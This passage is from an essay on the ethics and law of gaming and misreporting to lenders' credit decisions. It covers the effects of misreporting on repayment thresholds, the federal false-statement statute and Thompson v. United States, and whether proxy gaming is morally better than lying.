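Gaming can increase autonomy by giving people some control over how institutions judge them, and it can be a form of protest. But it usually makes decisions less accurate, and people who don't game end up subsidizing those who do. Bambauer and Zarsky expect less accurate credit scoring to make credit tighter for everyone. Lenders may also give more weight to features that are hard to change, such as occupation or zip code, which can hurt people in poor neighborhoods who never gamed anything. Gaming and the measures against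 it also take time and money.

Misreporting tightens credit when it pushes the repayment rate below what the lender needs. Suppose a lender needs 90% of its borrowers to repay, and 92% of its 1,000 honest borrowers do. If it also accepts 100 misreporters who each have a 70% chance of repaying, the average falls to 90%. If it accepts any more of them, it has to raise its threshold or its interest rate. Misreporters who are as likely to repay as honest borrowers don't lower the average. This objection therefore applies mainly to unqualified applicants, including those who wrongly believe they qualify.

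Even a qualified applicant who misreports can do harm by making lenders trust applicants less. A lender that discovers false incomes may ask everyone for more documents, without checking which of the liars would have repaid. It may also stop offering recourse if it thinks applicants will fake the required change, so someone who lies because they have no recourse could help deprive others of it. A single lie probably has little effect, but if misreporting is justified for one applicant, it is justified for everyone in the same position.

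Whether an applicant may misreport is less clear when lying is already common. The lender that raised its threshold from 60 to 70 did so because it expected applicants to add ten points, so a qualified person with a score of 62 will be rejected unless they misreport too. If they do, the lender makes the decision it intends for people like them, and nobody is misled about whether they qualify. This is a fairly good argument for misreporting, since an honest applicant would otherwise suffer a penalty they did nothing to deserve. But each such report confirms the lender's expectation and helps keep the threshold at 70 for people who refuse to lie.

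Bambauer and Zarsky deliberately leave illegal discrimination out of their analysis and assume that the institution is allowed to use the features it uses. Their concern for accuracy is therefore not an objection to the applicant with the false address, because that lie makes the lender's decision more accurate.

### The law on false statements

The argument for misreporting is not a defense under American law. Section 1014 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement, or willfully overvalue property, to influence a covered lender's decision on a loan. Violators can be fined up to $1,000,000, imprisoned for up to 30 years, or both. Until 1989, the limits were $5,000 and two years. Covered lenders include federally insured banks, federal credit unions and, since 2009, mortgage lending businesses.

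The section makes no exception for applicants who would have repaid or whom the lender treated unfairly. The false statement also doesn't have to be *material*, meaning capable of affecting the decision. The Supreme Court declined to add this requirement in 1997 because the text doesn't contain it, as the law firm Cadwalader explains in *Supreme Court excludes misleading statements from false statement liability*.

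But in March 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1014 doesn't cover statements that are misleading without being false, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025). The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, March 2025)* (2025) reports that Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans totaling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told representatives of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over collection, that he had borrowed $110,000, and he didn't mention the rest. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether his statement was false.

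Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. The ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says* reports that Thompson served four months, and he had also been convicted of filing false tax returns. Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, lists 28 prosecutions under section 1014 in fiscal year 2026 as of March, although prosecutors can also charge loan fraud under other laws. A small chance of prosecution lowers the expected penalty for misreporting but does not affect whether the lie is wrong.

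### Whether proxy gaming is better than lying

The law treats an applicant who conceals a debt very differently from one who opens unused credit accounts. Bambauer and Zarsky similarly distinguish altering an input from altering one's conduct, and note that American law commonly prohibits deceit. But they find that these can be hard to tell apart. For example, if someone in a wellness program attaches a fitness tracker to a dog, the tracker records real steps that the person didn't take.

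Both applicants hope the lender will draw a false conclusion. They may do equal harm to the lender and to other borrowers, since neither becomes more likely to repay. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences would therefore see little difference between them, apart from the risk of punishment and any loss of trust.

Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that people tend to call gaming by poorer people cheating but may call similar behavior by richer people shrewd. Families who pay for test coaching break no rule, although the coaching may hardly improve their children's readiness for college. If lying is wrong because it takes advantage of others, some legal gaming is wrong for the same reason.

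Still, lying wrongs the lender in a way that gaming doesn't. An applicant who signs a false statement asks the lender to rely on it and betrays that trust. Opening unused accounts gives the lender true information, and the lender chooses what to conclude from it, so proxy gaming is easier to justify against an unfair rule. Both of Keswani and Celis's examples are proxy gaming, since the activists actually change their posts and the borrower pays off the card.

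An applicant can also betray the lender's trust with a true statement. Someone who mentions one loan of $110,000 in order to hide another $109,000 of debt is morally closer to a liar than to someone who opens an account and doesn't use it, whether or not section 1014 covers the omission. The lender can simply stop counting unused accounts, but to protect itself against deceptive statements about debt, it has to check every applicant's statements, including those of honest applicants.
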